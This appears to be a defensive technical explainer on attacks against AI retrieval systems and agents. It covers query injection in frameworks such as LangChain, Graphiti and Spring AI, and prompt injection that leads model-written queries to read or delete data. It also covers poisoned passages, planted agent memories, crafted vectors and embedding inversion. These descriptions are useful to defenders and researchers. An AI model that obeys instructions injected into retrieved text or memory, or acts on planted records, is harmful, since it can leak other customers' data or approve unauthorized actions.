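Suppose the agent has to look up order 1042. The program can paste the number into a piece of SQL:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = 1042`

Or it can send the database a query with a gap in it, and send the number separately as a parameter:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`

Both versions return the same status when the customer types an order number. If the customer types "my last one" instead, the first version makes those words part of the SQL, and the database returns an error because it can't parse them. In the second version, the structure of the query is already fixed, so the database treats the words only as a value, which matches no order. The customer meant no harm, but the error shows that in the first version the database interprets customers' text as SQL, so someone who knows SQL could type text that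 changes what the query does.

Using a parameter does not restrict who may see an order. If the customer asks for order 1043, which belongs to someone else, the second version returns its status too, unless the query also requires the order to belong to the logged-in user.

Databases generally accept parameters in place of values, but often not in place of column, table or label names. If a customer or a model can choose a filter's keys, the program therefore has to check each key against a list of permitted names or escape it, marking special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text.

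### Frameworks that paste

LlamaIndex built queries unsafely in several of its vector store connectors. Wiz's *CVE-2025-1793* lists eight, including those for ClickHouse, Couchbase, Oracle and SingleStore. According to MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025), an attacker could read and write data and, depending on how a web application used the library, reach other users' records. The flaw's severity score of 9.8 is based on an attacker who has network access but no account. A public chatbot that passes customers' text to one of these connectors would be exposed to such an attacker, but the flaw poses little risk to applications that use LlamaIndex with other stores. Version 0.12.28 contains the fix.

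A metadata filter can allow SQL injection through its keys even when its values are protected. LangGraph can store its checkpoints in SQLite, a database kept in a single file, and search them by metadata. In CVE-2025-67644, it inserted the filter's keys into the SQL without checking them. The flaw endangers only applications that accept keys from an untrusted source (NVD, *CVE-2025-67644 Detail*, 2025). In those applications, anyone who controls the keys can run arbitrary SQL queries (GitLab, *CVE-2025-67644*, 2025).

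The severity score of 7.3 in MITRE's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint is vulnerable to SQL Injection via metadata filter key* (2025) is based on an attacker who has an account and local access. An application that copied filter keys from web requests would be easier to attack. The record lists the affected product as LangGraph before 3.0.1, but the flaw is in a separate package for SQLite checkpoints, so operators need to check that package's version.

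The llmware framework had the reverse problem. It checked filter keys against an allowed list but inserted the values into SQL queries without escaping them. OSV's *llmware 0.4.6 SQL Injection via unescaped filter values* describes how an attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2026-85689, to read rows outside the caller's permitted scope. Until llmware's release notes confirm a fix, applications should not pass it filter values from users.

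LangChain4j, a Java library for building language-model applications, pasted filter keys into SQL in its connectors for pgvector and the MariaDB database. MITRE's *LangChain4j* (2026) gives the flaw, CVE-2026-55405, a severity score of 7.6. An attacker with a low-privilege account could extract data, stall the database or delete rows through a bulk-delete function. Miggo's *CVE-2026-55405* notes that the function for adding entries was safe because it used SQL parameters. Applications were also safe if their developers chose the keys in advance, but might not have been if they let a model write the filters.

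The clearest evidence for using query parameters to prevent injection comes from Graphiti, which stores an agent's memory as a graph. A client could limit a search to records with certain labels. Graphiti inserted those labels directly into Cypher queries for Neo4j, FalkorDB and Neptune, but passed them as parameters for Kuzu. Only Kuzu was unaffected by the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-32247, according to MITRE's *Graphiti vulnerable to Cypher Injection via unsanitized node_labels in search filters* (2026).

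An attacker could exploit the Graphiti flaw directly or by getting a connected language model to search with labels the attacker chose. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2504*, the damage is limited to what Graphiti's own database account has permission to do. Version 0.28.2 fixed the flaw.

Injection can do more harm through functions that change the database than through those that search it. In version 2.6.5 of the agent framework Agno, the function that deletes ClickHouse entries by metadata was vulnerable to injection. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10105* (2026), an attacker could delete every row.

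R2R, a retrieval server, pasted the name of a new index into an SQL command. An attacker could include further commands in the name, and these ran by default as a database superuser, which bypasses permission checks. The news site Forkast reports that this flaw, CVE-2026-82526, has a score of 9.8 and affected all versions through 3.6.6, with no patch available at the time. Operators could have limited the damage by giving R2R an ordinary database account.

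### Queries the model writes

Parameters don't help when the model writes the query, because there is no fixed structure to put a value into. LangChain's graph question-answering chain, GraphCypherQAChain, asks a model to write a Cypher query and then runs it, so an attacker might not need to know Cypher. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the chain read, change or delete data, including other tenants' data.

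The published scores for this flaw range from low to critical. NVD gives it 9.8. Huntr, which issued the CVE number, gives it 4.9 in MITRE's *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024), and OSV's *GHSA-45pg-36p6-83v9* (2024) also lists 2.1 under CVSS version 4. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact as low because LangChain had already told developers in its documentation to restrict the chain's database access, and because an attack requires an endpoint that accepts users' input.

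Red Hat's argument works for an analyst who runs the chain alone with a restricted account, but it is weaker for a public chatbot, which is meant to accept users' input. Huntr's low rating for the effect on availability is also hard to reconcile with its own description, which includes the deletion of all data.

MITRE lists LangChain versions before 0.3.0 as affected. After an upgrade, scanners stop flagging the vulnerability, but *GraphCypherQAChain* still runs queries that a model writes. According to LangChain's documentation, developers must acknowledge that the chain can make dangerous requests, and the setting for this is off by default in LangChain's code. The main protection LangChain recommends is a database account with as few permissions as possible. According to its guide to graph questions, this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

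Langroid, another framework, had to fix the same problem in two agents. Its SQL agent ran whatever the model wrote, which let an attacker run code on the server. Version 0.63.0 fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-25879, but left the Neo4j agent unchanged. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55615* describes how an attacker could still read or destroy a whole graph. If the server had certain administrative procedures enabled, the attacker could also run operating system commands. The malicious text could come from a user or from a document the agent retrieved. Version 0.65.5 fixed the Neo4j agent.

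A framework can inspect the model's query before running it, but the inspection has to recognise every harmful form. The read-only mode of Neo4j's MCP server was supposed to reject queries that change data. In versions before 0.6.0, some queries bypassed this check by calling procedures, which are ready-made functions inside the database. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2626* (2026) gives this flaw a score of only 2.3. According to the entry, the new version has stricter checks, but the entry recommends limiting the database account's permissions as the only way to guarantee what the server can do.

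A read-only database account is therefore safer than a read-only mode in the software in front of it, but it only protects the data from being changed. If the kitchen shop's agent has a read-only account that covers every shop's orders, the model can still write a query that returns them all.

The software firm could avoid model-written queries for most tasks. A developer would write a fixed query for looking up an order, and the model would choose that query and supply only the order number, which the program could pass as a parameter. The agent could not then answer questions the developer hadn't planned for. This would matter little for a refund agent but might frustrate a manager exploring sales data.

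### Old flaw or new problem?

Many security engineers would call all of this ordinary injection. MITRE's records for LlamaIndex, LangChain and LangGraph's SQLite store all classify the flaws as SQL injection, even though LangChain's chain generates Cypher queries. These engineers would argue that developers have known the remedy for decades and that calling the flaws an AI problem distracts from it.

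LangGraph should have checked its filter keys, whether a person or a model supplied them. Attackers can also reach such a flaw through a language model, as they could with Graphiti, but the same fix blocks both kinds of attack.

A malicious query written by a model is closer to an authorization failure than to injection. In ordinary injection, the software mistakes a value for an instruction. Here, it runs a query that it requested from the model, so better escaping would not help. The firm has given a database account to a program that follows instructions from untrusted sources, and the most important decision is what that account may do.

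Research on RAG has paid little attention to either kind. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 papers and lists five types of attack, including poisoning the stored documents and recovering text from embeddings, but not query injection. Researchers may regard query injection as a web security problem, but someone who planned a system's defences from that list would miss it.

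### When a filter is the only wall between customers

If the software firm keeps every shop's documents in one collection, a filter on the shop's name may be all that separates them. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, another shop's private ticket had the second-highest similarity to the kettle message. A correct filter removes that ticket, but if an attacker can add an alternative condition that accepts any shop, the ticket ranks second again. The attacker doesn't need to break the database login, and the server logs the query as a search by the firm's own application.

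Even if the application sets the shop's name itself, pasting the customer's topic into the same filter means that text in the topic can change how the database parses the whole filter, including the part that names the shop.

One release of Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, fixed two injection flaws. The first let logged-in users alter filters that separated tenants or restricted documents by role, because the framework didn't escape the values (Spring, *CVE-2026-22729*, 2026). The second, in the framework's MariaDB connector, could let a logged-in attacker run arbitrary SQL. Wiz's *CVE-2026-22730* gives it a severity score of 8.8.

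Agent memory had the same weakness. Spring AI can store past conversations in a vector database and retrieve them by filtering on the conversation's identifier. Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) describes how an attacker could put filter logic in the identifier and read other users' chats, including any passwords in them. The flaw affects only applications that accept the identifier from the user. It is safer to generate the identifier on the server and check that it belongs to the logged-in user.

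Spring AI's developers fixed seven such flaws in four rounds of releases between March 17 and May 8, 2026. Among the later ones, Spring's *CVE-2026-22743* (2026) affected a connector for Neo4j, and Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) affected several filter translators. Spring's *CVE-2026-40978* (2026) for Cosmos DB and Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) for Milvus involved the document identifiers that an application supplies when it deletes entries. An operator who installed only the first round of fixes would still have had the other five flaws.

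The problem recurs partly because each database's filter language has its own special characters, so every connector needs its own escaping. LangGraph's Redis connector for JavaScript also failed to escape keys and values, which could let an attacker bypass access controls, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27022 Detail* (2026). Some databases accept a filter as structured data instead of text, which removes much of the need for escaping.

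| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Possible result | Fixed in | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex CVE-2025-1793 | Text passed to a vulnerable connector | Read and write data | 0.12.28 | MITRE |
| LangChain CVE-2024-8309 | Text the model reads | Read, change or delete the graph | 0.3.0 | MITRE |
| LangGraph SQLite CVE-2025-67644 | Filter keys | Run arbitrary SQL queries | 3.0.1 | NVD |
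| LangGraph Redis CVE-2026-27022 | Filter keys or values | Bypass access controls | 1.0.2 | NVD |
| Graphiti CVE-2026-32247 | Labels in a search | Run Cypher with the connection's privileges | 0.28.2 | MITRE |
| LangChain4j CVE-2026-55405 | Filter keys, and text values in MariaDB | Extract or delete rows | 1.2.1-beta8, 1.5.1-beta11, 1.11.8-beta19, 1.16.3-beta26 | MITRE |
| Langroid CVE-2026-55615 | Text the model reads | Read or destroy the graph, sometimes run commands | 0.65.5 | Rapid7 |
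| Spring AI CVE-2026-22729 | Filter values | Read other tenants' documents | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 | Spring |
| Spring AI CVE-2026-22730 | MariaDB filter values | Run arbitrary SQL | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 | Wiz |
| Spring AI CVE-2026-22743 | Neo4j filter keys | Alter the query, make the server contact other machines | 1.0.5, 1.1.4 | Spring |
| Spring AI CVE-2026-40966 | Conversation identifier | Read other users' chats | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 | Spring |
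| Spring AI CVE-2026-40967 | Filter keys or values | Alter the search | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 | Spring |
| Spring AI CVE-2026-40978 | Cosmos DB document identifiers | Run arbitrary SQL | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 | Spring |
| Spring AI CVE-2026-41705 | Milvus document identifiers | Delete data | 1.0.7, 1.1.6 | Spring |

### Row permissions and separate collections

With row-level security, the database separates the shops' data instead of the application. The administrator writes a rule that an account may see only its own shop's rows, and PostgreSQL applies it in addition to the query's own filter. An attacker who alters the filter can then get more of the kitchen shop's documents, but not another shop's.

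The protection depends on which account the application uses to log in. PostgreSQL's superusers bypass these rules, and so does a table's owner unless an administrator applies the rules to the owner too, so an application that logs in as a superuser or an exempt owner gets no protection. Many applications also use one account for all shops and tell the database at the start of each request which shop the request is for. An attacker who can only alter a filter may be unable to change that setting, but one who can run any SQL might be able to. Giving each shop a separate account prevents this, provided none of the accounts can switch to another.

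Separate collections are a simpler way to limit what an altered filter can expose, because the kitchen shop's collection contains no other shop's documents. The application still has to choose the right collection, and it should do so based on the login. If one database account can open all the collections, an attacker who can write whole queries may be able to open them too.

| Arrangement | Attacker can alter a filter | Attacker can run any query the account allows |
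|---|---|---|
| Filter built by the application | Other shops' documents exposed | Other shops' documents exposed |
| Row permissions, one shared account | Other shops protected | Exposed if the account can change which shop it is serving |
| Row permissions, one account per shop | Other shops protected | Other shops protected |
| Separate collections, one shared account | Other shops protected | Other collections exposed |
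| Separate collections, one account per shop | Other shops protected | Other shops protected |

These protections assume that the database enforces its own permissions correctly, which the PostgreSQL flaws fixed in November 2026 show it doesn't always do.

A firm with a dozen large customers can probably maintain a separate collection and account for each. For a firm serving thousands of small shops, that may be too much overhead, and a shared account with row permissions is a reasonable choice for searches whose structure a developer has fixed. If the firm also wants a model to write queries for one shop's manager, it should run them under an account that can read only that shop's data.

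## Tampering with stored content and recovering text from embeddings

A database that enforces every permission correctly can still return a false refund rule if someone has stored one in it. Attackers can misuse stored content in four ways without running code or altering a query.

A stored passage can contain false information, such as a rule that a kitchen shop refunds broken goods without checking the order, or an indirect prompt injection, such as a line telling the agent to approve a refund. Search disruption attacks use the vectors to keep the right passage out of the results or make the wrong ones appear across many searches. Embedding inversion breaches confidentiality by reconstructing the original text from vectors an attacker has obtained.

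How much an attacker can tamper with depends on how they reach the store. A customer who submits a support ticket chooses only the words, and the software firm's program splits the ticket into chunks, embeds them and labels them. Someone with a stolen database key can write any text, vector or label, and can delete the real refund policy.

| Harm | Attacker who can only submit documents | Attacker who can write to the database |
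|---|---|---|
| False content | Possible | Possible, and the attacker can also delete the true version |
| Indirect prompt injection | Possible | Possible |
| Search disruption | Limited, because the firm's program computes the vectors | Possible |
| Embedding inversion | Not possible without a copy of the vectors | Possible if the account can also read vectors |

### False passages among millions of true ones

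The best-known experiment with false content, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), needed only the weaker kind of access. The attacker could add texts to the collection but could not read it, query the language model or inspect the embedding model. For each factual question in a chosen set, the researchers picked a wrong answer and added five false passages to a collection of 2,681,468 texts. The system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the targeted questions.

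Five passages are about 0.0002% of the two and a half million in that collection. The collection's size gave little protection because a search returns only the few nearest entries, so a false passage only has to outrank other passages on its own topic.

Zou and colleagues explain that a false passage must rank high enough for the search to return it and be persuasive enough to change the model's answer. Anything that interferes with either requirement weakens the attack, and many working systems include processing steps that the simplest experiments leave out.

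One such step is reranking, in which a second, slower model processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on a small Llama model. The attack succeeded on 72.6% of questions without a reranker and on 34.8% or 31.6% with one, depending on the reranker. Neither reranker had been trained on malicious text.

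That protection failed against an attack the researchers designed for rerankers. An attacker who could inspect the reranker succeeded on 72.2% and 71.0% of questions, and one who couldn't succeeded on 63.0% and 66.8%. With one false passage per question instead of five, the attack succeeded on 58.6%. These were weak systems, though. Before any attack, the Llama model without a reranker answered only 33.4% of the questions correctly.

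Cutting documents into chunks can also spoil an attack, because it may separate the words that match the question from the false claim. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a malicious document's similarity to the question survived in its best chunk. For PoisonedRAG documents cut into small chunks, the median was 32%, and they estimate that a chunk must keep about 70% to get past a reranker. Their own attack, which accounts for chunking, kept 81%. *Confundo* (2026) criticizes earlier experiments for often using documents too short to need chunking.

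However, an attacker can write a document short enough that chunking is unlikely to split it. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) allows the attacker one passage of at most 100 words, about the length of an ordinary chunk.

Defences designed specifically against false passages have been only partly effective. Two that Yang and colleagues tested reduced their attack's success rate from 72.2% to 69.2% and 48.0%, respectively. Answering 100 questions took about 25 and 17 minutes with these defences, compared with three and a half minutes without them.

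A lower attack success rate may also hide new mistakes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. They found that defences could prevent some attacks while introducing the attacker's wrong answer on other questions. They also distinguished replies that endorse the wrong answer from those that only mention it. Zhurekbay and colleagues count any reply containing the wrong answer as a successful attack, even if the model mentions it only to reject it.

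### Do newer models resist false passages?

Newer models reject some false claims that older ones accepted, but the improvement is uneven. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five single-passage attacks on eight models from four vendors. No attack was the strongest on every model, and the attacks lost effectiveness at different rates from one group of models to another.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines AI agents that work on security challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some false claims that Opus 4 had adopted. When an attack failed, the agent had often retrieved the false passage but found stronger evidence against it. One false claim still misled Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini.

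More capable models can also be easier to mislead. The attack in *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads a false conclusion over several documents that the model has to connect. It succeeded on 88.0% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash but 46.0% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect them.

The choice of questions affects the results as much as the choice of model. *Architecture Matters* (2026) warns that GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the benchmark's answers in training. That could help it reject a passage that names the wrong winner of a famous prize. Its training is unlikely to have covered the kitchen shop's refund policy, so experiments with public facts may understate the danger to private documents.

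The shop knows which documents are official, information that these benchmarks do not provide. It can keep customers' tickets and its policies in separate collections, and search only the policies when the agent needs a rule. It can also enforce the refund limit in ordinary program code, where no retrieved passage can change it. This is safer than relying on the model's judgement, especially since none of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

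### Instructions hidden in stored text

The same ticket can carry both a false claim and an indirect prompt injection into the store, though Mu and colleagues classify the injection as a separate attack. The injection can affect every customer whose question retrieves it until someone finds and deletes it.

Yang and colleagues' comparison included passages that explicitly told the model which answer to give. These succeeded on 67.2% of questions without a reranker but only 2.4% or 4.6% with one, a much steeper drop than for false claims. The reranker ranked them lower because a bare command is a poor answer to a question.

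Those low figures do not justify relying on a reranker. The researchers redesigned their false claims to get past it but did not redesign the instructions. An instruction inside an otherwise useful passage might rank well, because a reranker scores passages for relevance and does not check them for commands. The experiment also measured wrong answers from small models, whereas a shop would worry more about an agent taking actions such as issuing refunds.

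Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions reliably and with few false alarms. False claims are harder to detect because they can look like any other factual passage. An instruction detector is worth having, but it would miss a plausible false refund rule. Requiring a person to approve large refunds limits the damage from both injected instructions and false claims.

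### False memories

False content can also enter through an agent's memory, because an agent may save something it has read and later treat it as its own experience. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested this on a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework running on GPT-4o. The agent saves records of successful tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples for new work.

The attacker supplied a document that looked like ordinary documentation but contained code. When the agent ran the code, it created a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 harmful ones, which recommended shortcuts such as skipping data checks. In a test with 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were harmful, although harmful records made up only 9% of the store. The agent combined results from keyword and embedding searches, so a harmful record needed to match only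 one of them.

This result has two limitations. An agent that runs code from an untrusted document already has a serious security problem, possibly worse than a false memory. The reported figure measures how often the agent retrieved harmful records, not how often it followed them, and a newer model might ignore them.

A memory of 110 records is also very small. In a store with thousands of genuine records about the same tasks, the harmful ones would face more competition for retrieval, and Srivastava and He acknowledge that larger and more varied tests are needed. They also describe MINJA, an earlier attack that planted malicious records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries.

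MINJA's route is more worrying for the kitchen shop because all its customers can send queries. A customer might get the agent to save a record of a refund approved without a receipt, and the agent might later follow that example with another customer. Keeping each customer's memories separate would limit the damage to that customer's own conversations. If the agent needs shared examples, an employee can review them before they are added to the shared memory.

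### Vectors that hide or crowd out the right answer

An attacker who can write to the database can change its search results by editing only the embeddings. Suppose the shop's real refund rule has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity to the kettle message, whose embedding is (1, 0), is 0.96, so it ranks above the false rule, which scores 0.8. If the attacker changes the real rule's embedding to (0.28, 0.96), its similarity falls to 0.28 and the false rule ranks first. The real rule's text is unchanged, so an employee who opens the entry will still see the correct policy.

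Hiding entries one at a time works only if the attacker knows which ones matter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, studied an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know what anyone will ask. The attacker adds vectors close to so many others that they crowd the results for unrelated questions.

This is possible because of how distances behave in high-dimensional spaces. If points are scattered at random around a centre, the average squared distance between two points is twice the average squared distance from a point to the centre. In two dimensions this hardly matters, because most points have a close neighbour. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all distances are close to these averages, so the centre can be closer to most points than their nearest neighbours are. Real embeddings form clusters by topic, and the same effect occurs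 within each cluster.

The researchers, who had access to all the stored vectors, added malicious vectors numbering 1% of the collection. At least one then appeared in the top ten results for 46 to 94% of queries, depending on the data and the embedding model. The same kind of attack on a question-answering system lowered its accuracy score from 51.8 to 37.0 on one benchmark and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder one.

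The attacker doesn't always need to read the database. Another version of the attack used only public questions and the same embedding model as the target, and its malicious vectors took more than 30% of the top ten places in 10 of 14 datasets. The attack was less effective on the other four because their questions and documents were already very similar in the embedding space. The attacker still has to get the vectors into the database, either by writing to it or by planting them in a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings.

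The attack also worked on a collection of 138 million documents, where the version based on public questions reached the top ten for 89.8% of queries. However, the number of vectors the attacker must insert grows with the collection. One per cent is about 90,000 vectors for the nine-million-document benchmark and would be 1.38 million for the larger collection. An operator who monitors the number of new entries could notice an increase of that size, but would hardly notice five false passages.

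When Li and colleagues enlarged the collections by half with documents from other datasets, the malicious share of the top ten results barely changed on one benchmark but fell from about 77% to 33% on another. The second drop is substantial, although they call the effect limited. Deleting genuine documents helped the attacker slightly.

One defence is to search with a sample of stored vectors, count how often each entry comes back and remove those that appear unusually often. This reduced the malicious share on one benchmark from 77% to 7% and kept 96% of the correct results. It reduced the share only from 93% to 92% when the malicious vectors were based on public questions, because those vectors lie near users' questions and not near the stored documents. Searching with a sample of real questions might therefore catch more of these vectors.

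Rebuilding the index doesn't remove the malicious vectors, since it copies them into the new index. Embedding all the text again with a new model removes them because it replaces every vector. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often in large systems, but a small organization could probably afford it after a suspected break-in. The false text would remain, with a vector that matches it, and someone would still have to delete it.

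### From an embedding back to its text

Copying vectors without altering them can also do harm. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding. A second model then repeatedly embedded the guess, compared the result with the stolen vector and corrected the wording. The attacker needed the vector and the ability to run the same embedding model on text they chose.

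Repeated correction made a large difference. For passages of 32 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, exact recovery rose from zero after one correction to 40.2% after 20. The best setting in that study recovered 92% of such passages exactly, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

With a single correction and an OpenAI encoder, the exact recovery rate fell from 5.2% for passages of about 32 tokens to 1.4% for passages of about 81. The longer reconstructions still scored 68 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals, so an attacker could have learned a good deal from them even when they were not exact.

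Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN (2025), which uses a few leaked vectors along with queries to the encoder. Zero2Text (2026) needs only the ability to query the encoder, without leaked examples or special training. All the attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* surveys require either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Keeping the encoder private therefore gives some protection, but anyone with an account can query a commercial encoder.

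Elaasar and Lopes applied the method of Morris and colleagues to two current commercial encoders. They used 800 texts in each category, each 60 to 80 characters long (roughly one short sentence), and allowed at most five corrections. They ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces when checking for an exact match.

| Encoder | General instructions recovered exactly | Health-related instructions recovered exactly |
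|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but that doesn't mean newer encoders are safer. The rate was also lower for GTR-base, an encoder that Morris and colleagues had attacked too. The two studies used different texts, and the newer one allowed fewer corrections. In the newer study, the attack recovered more text from the OpenAI encoder's embeddings than from the older open model's.

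The high rate for health-related text also needs careful interpretation. The texts were questions and requests about health, not patients' records, and many followed stock patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which may have made them easier to reconstruct. The researchers did not separately measure the recovery of names, numbers or other sensitive details, which would matter most in a real leak.

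### Why embeddings aren't anonymous

Some organisations keep embeddings and discard the original text to hold less personal data. Elaasar and Lopes warn that someone may still be able to recover the text from the embeddings. An embedding of a customer's complaint encodes the complaint's text, so removing the customer's name from the label beside the embedding doesn't remove any name in the complaint itself.

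These experiments don't show that an attacker could recover half of the kitchen shop's tickets word for word. A ticket is usually longer than one sentence, and an inexact reconstruction can get an order number wrong. But even a partial reconstruction could reveal that a particular customer was ill or in debt, so a low rate of exact recovery is not evidence that customers are anonymous.

Most retrieval systems store the text next to the vector, so a thief who copies both doesn't need inversion. Inversion matters more when the thief gets only the vectors, for example from a vector index saved without its documents or from data sent to an outside contractor. The safest rule is to give embeddings the same access restrictions as the text. When the shop deletes a customer's ticket, it should also delete the ticket's vectors, including those in caches and backups.

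Another possible protection is adding random noise to the vectors, which *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) includes in a repeat of the 2023 work. Noise makes the original text harder to reconstruct, but it also moves each vector away from its proper neighbours, so too much noise makes search results worse.

### What a signature can detect

A May 2026 survey by Wanger found no built-in way to detect altered vectors in seven vector database products: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. The products also don't check for unusual vectors on arrival or record where vectors came from in a way that others can verify. The survey leaves out checks that operators build themselves.

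Wanger proposes VectorPin, which signs each vector together with its source text and embedding model. When the firm's program embeds a passage, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text and another of the vector. It combines these with the model's name and signs the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hashes and check them against the signature. The firm can run this check each time the agent retrieves a passage, or on the whole collection every night.

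In the example of the hidden refund rule, the check would fail because the changed vector would no longer match its hash. The system also distinguishes a changed vector from changed text, a different model or an unknown key. Vectors that an attacker inserts directly into the database would have no valid signature, so the agent could discard them if the firm required a signature on every entry. Wanger also shows that someone with write access could hide unrelated data inside embeddings. The signature check would expose this if the data were added after signing.

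Checking the signatures on individual entries doesn't reveal whether an entry is missing. If an attacker deleted the refund policy, the signatures on the remaining entries would still be valid. An attacker could also copy a signed entry into another collection, where its signature would remain valid unless the signed data included the original collection's name. As with a signed index file, the firm has to keep the key where the database account can't read it.

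The more basic limit is that a signature can verify that a text and its embedding are unchanged, but not that the text is true. If a customer submits a ticket containing a false refund rule, the firm's program will embed it correctly and sign it like any other ticket. VectorPin would not have stopped PoisonedRAG if the false passages had arrived through the normal route.

Signed memories have the same weakness. Srivastava and He suggest that an agent sign each record after completing a task successfully, which would expose records inserted from outside. But if a misleading document led the agent to take an unsafe shortcut that seemed to work, the agent would sign the record of that shortcut too.

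Public datasets with ready-made embeddings can include malicious vectors, and if the firm signs the vectors as they arrive, it will certify the malicious ones too. It should instead discard the supplied vectors and compute its own from the text, so that an outsider can no longer choose where an entry appears in the search.

Signatures are more useful against false content if they also record who supplied it. The firm could add the submitter's identity to the signed data, and the agent could then ignore customers' tickets when it looks up a refund rule. The false ticket would still be in the database with a valid signature, but the agent wouldn't treat it as the shop's policy.

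## Confirmed attacks and breaches

Most of the flaws described so far are publicly documented but have no known victims. But by the end of 2026, intruders had broken into one vector database company's cloud service, and attackers had stolen cloud credentials through MLflow, the tool for tracking and storing models.

Reports of attacks vary in how much they establish. A scale with five steps helps to compare them:

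| Step | What someone has established |
|---|---|
| Flaw reported | The software has a weakness |
| Demonstration published | The weakness can be exploited in a test |
| Attack attempts observed | A hostile party has tried to exploit something, perhaps on a decoy |
| Compromise confirmed | An outsider got into a real organisation's system |
| Data loss confirmed | The outsider copied, altered or destroyed data there |

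A case can skip steps on the scale. For example, someone who logs in with a stolen password can cause a data loss without any software flaw. The scale also ranks cases by strength of evidence rather than harm, so a break-in whose extent nobody can determine may turn out worse than a confirmed theft of one unimportant file.

### The Qdrant Cloud breach

The German company behind the Qdrant database runs databases for customers through Qdrant Cloud. In early December 2026, it notified customers that outsiders had gained administrative access to part of that service. The fullest account of the notice is Antipov's (2026) *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, a Russian-language report published on December 6.

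The intruders broke in during late November with stolen credentials that Qdrant used to automate its internal operations. These gave them administrative rights over part of the infrastructure that manages the cloud, where they obtained more credentials that gave them access to the systems that run customers' clusters (a cluster is one customer's installation of the database). Qdrant has not explained how the first credentials were stolen, and Antipov's account does not link the break-in to the flaws in Qdrant's software. The read-only disks and default logins that the company pointed to in 2024 offer little protection against someone with valid internal credentials.

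Qdrant's security team noticed suspicious activity on December 3, so the intruders had access for at least three days and possibly more than a week. From 15:10 to 15:55 UTC that day, a change to database credentials disrupted the web console, the cloud API and downloads of program images by customers who host their own clusters. Antipov attributes this to continued interference by the attackers. Service returned after Qdrant reset the compromised credentials.

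The company then revoked the stolen access, replaced credentials, tightened network restrictions and expanded its logging. Incident response teams from its cloud partners joined the investigation. By December 6, Qdrant had not determined whether anyone took data from customers' clusters. The number of affected customers and the identity of the attackers were also unknown. The case is a confirmed compromise on the scale.

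In a later notice, *Security maintenance* (2026), Qdrant announced at 16:19 UTC on December 6 that urgent work on its Azure region in Southeast Asia would start at 16:45. Every cluster there would be unavailable for about half an hour while Qdrant replaced the underlying machines. The notice doesn't mention the breach, but replacing machines is a common way to remove an intruder's software, so a connection is plausible. Qdrant added that clusters in other regions were not affected, but this refers to the maintenance and doesn't rule out a breach in those regions.

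### What the missing logs leave open

The intruders held credentials that could read the directory of Qdrant Cloud users. Qdrant's investigators found no evidence that anyone copied customers' names and email addresses, but they cannot rule it out because Qdrant did not log reads of the directory.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance of a theft as investigators judge it before looking at the logs, and *d* the chance that a theft would leave a trace they can find. If they find nothing, and assuming that no innocent event looks like a theft, the remaining chance is:

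chance of theft after a clean search = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose, hypothetically, that *p*, the probability that data was stolen, is 50% before investigators search the logs, and that the search finds nothing. If the logs would catch nine thefts in ten, the probability falls to about 9%. If they would catch only one in five, it falls to about 44%, and with no logs it stays at 50%, however careful the search. The weight of any report of "no evidence of theft" likewise depends on what the logs would have caught.

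Misuse of stolen automation credentials can be hard to spot in logs because the legitimate program uses the same account, often at all hours. If a log recorded only the account name, the attacker's requests would look like the program's. Investigators also need the address each request came from and how much data it returned.

Qdrant advised customers to check the logs available to them for unfamiliar connections, and Qdrant's *Secure Every Deployment* lists audit logging as available on paid clusters. An audit log records requests to the database, but someone with administrative access to the underlying machine might copy its disk without sending any. Customers with a clean audit log can therefore rule out theft through database requests, but not theft by the kind of intruder Qdrant described. To rule that out, investigators need records of disk copies and machine logins, which Qdrant or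 its cloud partners would have to hold.

Logs also need protection, because an intruder who can edit them can remove evidence of the intrusion. The logs should go to a separate system where the database's administrators cannot change them.

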